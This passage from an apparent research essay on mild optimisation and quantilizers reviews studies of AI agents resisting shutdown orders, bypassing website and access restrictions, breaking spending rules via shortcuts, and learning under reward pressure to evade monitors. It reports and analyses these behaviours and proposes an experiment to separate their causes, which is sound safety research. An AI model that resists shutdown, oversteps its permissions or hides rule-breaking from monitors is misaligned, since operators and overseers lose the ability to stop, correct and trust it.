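The pressure to lower q is greater if companies don't bear all of the harm. If r is one in a million and a bypass does as much harm as losing 3,400 standard deviations of performance, the best q for society is 0.01. A company that bears a tenth of that harm would do best with a q of about 0.0012, even without a rival. Making the company liable for the full harm would remove this extra incentive to lower q, but it would still gain from beating competitors.

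On tasks that either succeed or fail, the pressure to select harder stops once q reaches p, because success is then certain. The pressure is strongest where a slightly better result wins the whole contract. Shah and colleagues call for agreed standards, partly to prevent a competitive race to the bottom on safety.

A standard that only set a minimum for q would be easy to get round. Another reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its ordinary work gradually improves. Suppose a company keeps q at 0.1 but trains each new base model to reproduce the outputs that the last quantilizer selected. After three rounds of selection, only the best 0.1% of the original distribution is left, and the bypass risk could be up to 1,000 times the original rate. A standard would therefore have to limit the total selection since the last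 base model whose bypass rate someone had measured.

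## Whether today's AI agents get round limits because they optimise hard

In some tests, AI agents bypass stop orders and other restrictions. Mild optimisation will make them respect these limits only if hard optimisation is why they get round them, and there are other possible causes. Their instructions may be unclear, or their training may have rewarded finishing tasks whatever stands in the way. They may also search so persistently while they work that they come across ways round a limit. Making an agent search less would help a lot in this last case, but much less in the other two.

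### Tests with a shutdown order

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). In Thorstad's description, each model had to solve a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

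Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. An instruction to comply cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

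Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which usually holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Finishing the task is worth the same in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain by how strongly a model pursues its goal.

Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind then removed all resistance in three models by also telling them how to shut down. The models still complied when they learned that a more capable system would replace them. They also complied every time the order came after they had finished their problems, which suggests they had been trying to complete the task rather than survive.

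Thorstad draws a cautious conclusion from the dispute. The tests covered one kind of task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe. But the DeepMind result doesn't show that the models had no motive to continue. A clearer instruction may make a model give more weight to obedience without removing that motive, which could still affect its behaviour in situations the instructions don't cover.

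### Restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites, including some US government agency sites. In some cases Claude obtained data that required a fee or special access. In others it exceeded a limit on the tool it used to read web pages, or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

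A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions wrongly said the models had no internet access and didn't specify which systems they were allowed to touch. One early model went ahead after trying and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning in the models. By recklessness it means that a model is willing to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

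### How much unclear instructions explain

The evidence from the four incidents is mixed on whether unclear instructions are to blame. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that the model had no authorisation, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour as the evidence that it was affecting real systems became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

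Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten AI agents seven office and computing tasks with limits such as spending rules, computing quotas and scheduled shutdowns. Each task had an official route and a shortcut. The researchers changed one condition at a time and ran each version 210 times.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
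|---|---|
| Clear ban, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Vague rule, official route open | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Clear ban, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Vague rules did make shortcuts more common, but blocking the official route had a much larger effect, even though the ban stayed clear. The researchers confirmed 83 shortcuts by reading the records of what each agent did. In 69 of them, the agent had opened the relevant policy first. (It may not have understood it.)

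Describing success as critical made no difference, but the official route was open in those runs, so even a maximiser would have gained little from the shortcut. The result therefore doesn't show whether the agents were weighing the value of success against the rule.

The runs with a blocked route are more informative. An agent that maximised its chance of finishing would have taken the shortcut whenever it could, yet in more than 80% of these runs the agents didn't take it. Some may have been unable to, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge, but others chose not to. In one task, the official route left a cloud budget short. GLM-5.1 broke the spending rule to cover the gap, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

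In 74 of the 83 confirmed shortcuts, the agent tried the official route first and took the shortcut later. This resembles a first-fit satisficer that accepts any plan that finishes the task, since the agent turns to a forbidden plan only after the permitted ones fail. If the agents do work this way, they already optimise mildly in one sense, and telling them to aim for "enough" would change nothing unless stopping with the task unfinished also counted as enough.

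A small follow-up with two Gemini models supports this. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs where the route was blocked. When the researchers added an approved way to report the obstacle, they took it in only 4 of 18. Reminding the models of the policy had the same effect, and so did stating the rule in the prompt.

If unclear instructions are the main cause, weaker optimisation should make little difference, because considering fewer options won't help an agent understand an order. Clearer orders, or a ranking like the one in Microsoft's draft code, would be an easier remedy.

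### Training that rewards finishing

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that resistance to shutdown comes from specific training choices, because different companies' models resisted at such different rates in the shutdown tests. The results from *Instrumental Choices* fit this explanation. All ten agents ran on the same simple software, but two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each. Training could produce such differences by rewarding completion, but it could also do so in other ways, such as by changing how a model reads an ambiguous instruction.

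*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains how rewards for completion could teach a model to break limits. Suppose that during training an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 10 if a monitor catches it breaking a rule. It finishes 40% of the time when it follows the rules, for an average of 4 points. When it breaks them, it finishes 90% of the time and the monitor catches it 20% of the time, for an average of 9 − 2 = 7. Training therefore favours breaking the rules. If the agent also learns to evade the monitor and is caught only 5% of the time, the average rises to 8.5. The penalty would then have to exceed 100 points, rather than 25, for following the rules to score higher on average.

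On this account, more training can make an agent less safe. Baum adds that separately training a model to respect rules may not be enough, because the model could learn to respect them only in situations that resemble that training. It may then explain a rule well when asked and still break it midway through a task.

Anthropic's investigation only partly supports this explanation. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and adding more tasks that trained for good conduct reduced it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. However, these findings concern biased reasoning, so rewards for completion might still have encouraged recklessness.

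Newer models also seem to behave better. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the ability to optimise were the main reason agents get round limits, we would expect more capable models to do worse, unless developers had also changed how they trained them.

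If training is the main cause, reducing optimisation at run time removes only what the extra search adds, and the habit remains. Developers would do better to change what the model learns. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) offer one way to do this in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor detects cheating during training, they confine what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which they remove afterwards. In small models this could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitor had missed, while the models still learned the task. Such a method could make an agent bypass limits less often without reducing how hard it pursues the task.

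### Searching harder at run time

The longer an agent looks for a solution, the more likely it is to find one that breaks a limit. If there is a 5% chance after each failed permitted plan that the next one is a bypass, the chance of at least one bypass reaches 64% after 20 failures. This can happen even if the agent never compares plans by score. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for many failed attempts.

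Mild optimisation should help most here. An agent that considered fewer plans, or gave up after a few failures, would bypass limits less often even if nobody changed its instructions or training. But it would also give up on hard tasks that it could have finished within its limits.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the others. *Instrumental Choices* shows that agents become more likely to take shortcuts when the official route fails, but it didn't vary how many plans an agent could try. Schlatter and colleagues varied the instructions, not the amount of search. It seems most likely that training gives agents a strong tendency to finish, that unclear instructions let this tendency override an order, and that long searches give it more opportunities to do so.

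### When the ordinary bypass rate is already high

Quantilizing over a model's own outputs limits the bypass rate to r/q, where r is now the model's ordinary rate rather than a person's. The table applies this limit to rates from the tests above and from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test by the UK AI Security Institute in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

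| Agent and test | Ordinary rate (r) | Limit at q = 0.5 | Limit at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, official route open | 1.9% | 3.8% | 19% |
| Ten agents, official route blocked | 17.6% | 35% | None |
| Mythos 5, UK test | 21% | 42% | None |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, simulation | About 30% | About 60% | None |
| Grok 4, told to allow shutdown | 72% | None | None |
| Mythos 5, simulation | About 80% | None | None |

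These rates come from unusual situations, and several concern limits on access rather than orders to halt. For example, Anthropic had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards for the UK test, and it expects such behaviour to be rare in ordinary use. But a guarantee matters most in unusual situations, and at q = 0.1 one remains only in the first row.

Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut 17.6% of the time and the shortcut always scores higher than stopping, choosing the highest-scoring of ten attempts raises the rate to 86%.

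Even a model that took no shortcuts in testing may not be a safe enough base for a quantilizer. GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs, so its shortcut rate in such tasks is, with 95% confidence, below about 1.8%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can multiply its base model's rate by up to ten, which would still allow a rate of up to 18%.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A few experiments do vary how much a model optimises. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly released language model, from different points in its training. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and coding. Each version responded to the same 76 written scenarios on topics such as evading shutdown, deceiving people and making copies of itself. Another model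 judged whether the responses showed this kind of reasoning.

| Stage of training | Answers showing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from comparisons between answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

The rate rose early and then fell well below where it started. It also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36% to 22%, although Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the stages in between. This counts against the view that more reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to avoid shutdown. But a maths problem gives a model little reason to gather resources or resist a halt, so training on long tasks might have a different effect. The peak is also uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55%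 of the answers at that stage.

The scenarios tested only what the model wrote, so they don't show whether it would obey a real order. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests best-of-n sampling, but on maths and reasoning questions. None of these studies both varies how hard an agent optimises and measures whether it obeys stop orders or keeps to a budget.

A decisive experiment would do both. Researchers could take versions of one model with different amounts of training on finishing tasks, and run them in a sealed environment. Some tasks would include a stop order and others a spending cap, with outside software ready to halt any agent that ignored them. For each version, the researchers would separately vary two things:

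- **Instructions.** Some would leave the priority of the limit unclear. Others would state it and explain how to comply.
- **Selection at run time.** The agent would draw 1, 4, 16 or 64 complete responses to each order and use the one with the highest task score. For comparison, it could pick at random from the best tenth, or take the first response above a threshold.

Suppose a single response bypasses the order 2% of the time. If bypasses always score highest, choosing the top-scoring response should raise the rate to about 8% with 4 responses, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. A rise like this would show that strong selection can cause bypasses, and that reducing it would help. If the rate was already high with one response and varied mainly with the amount of training, the training would be the cause. If clear instructions removed bypasses at every setting, better instructions would be enough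 for those tasks.

The causes could also combine. Clear instructions might cut the chance that a single response bypasses an order from 20% to 0.1%, which would look like a complete success in a small test. But an agent choosing among 64 responses could still bypass about 6% of orders.

A method from OpenAI could help show why training had an effect. Researchers train two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite things about what the model's graders prefer, then compare how the copies behave. One set of documents could imply that graders reward finishing the task, and the other that they reward stopping on request. If the first copy ignored more stop orders than the second, that would be evidence that the model breaks limits to earn what it thinks is the reward.

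The experiment would need about 1,100 stop orders in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the bypass rate from 2% to 4%. The tasks would also have to be realistic. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, so their behaviour there may not predict how they would respond to a real order.
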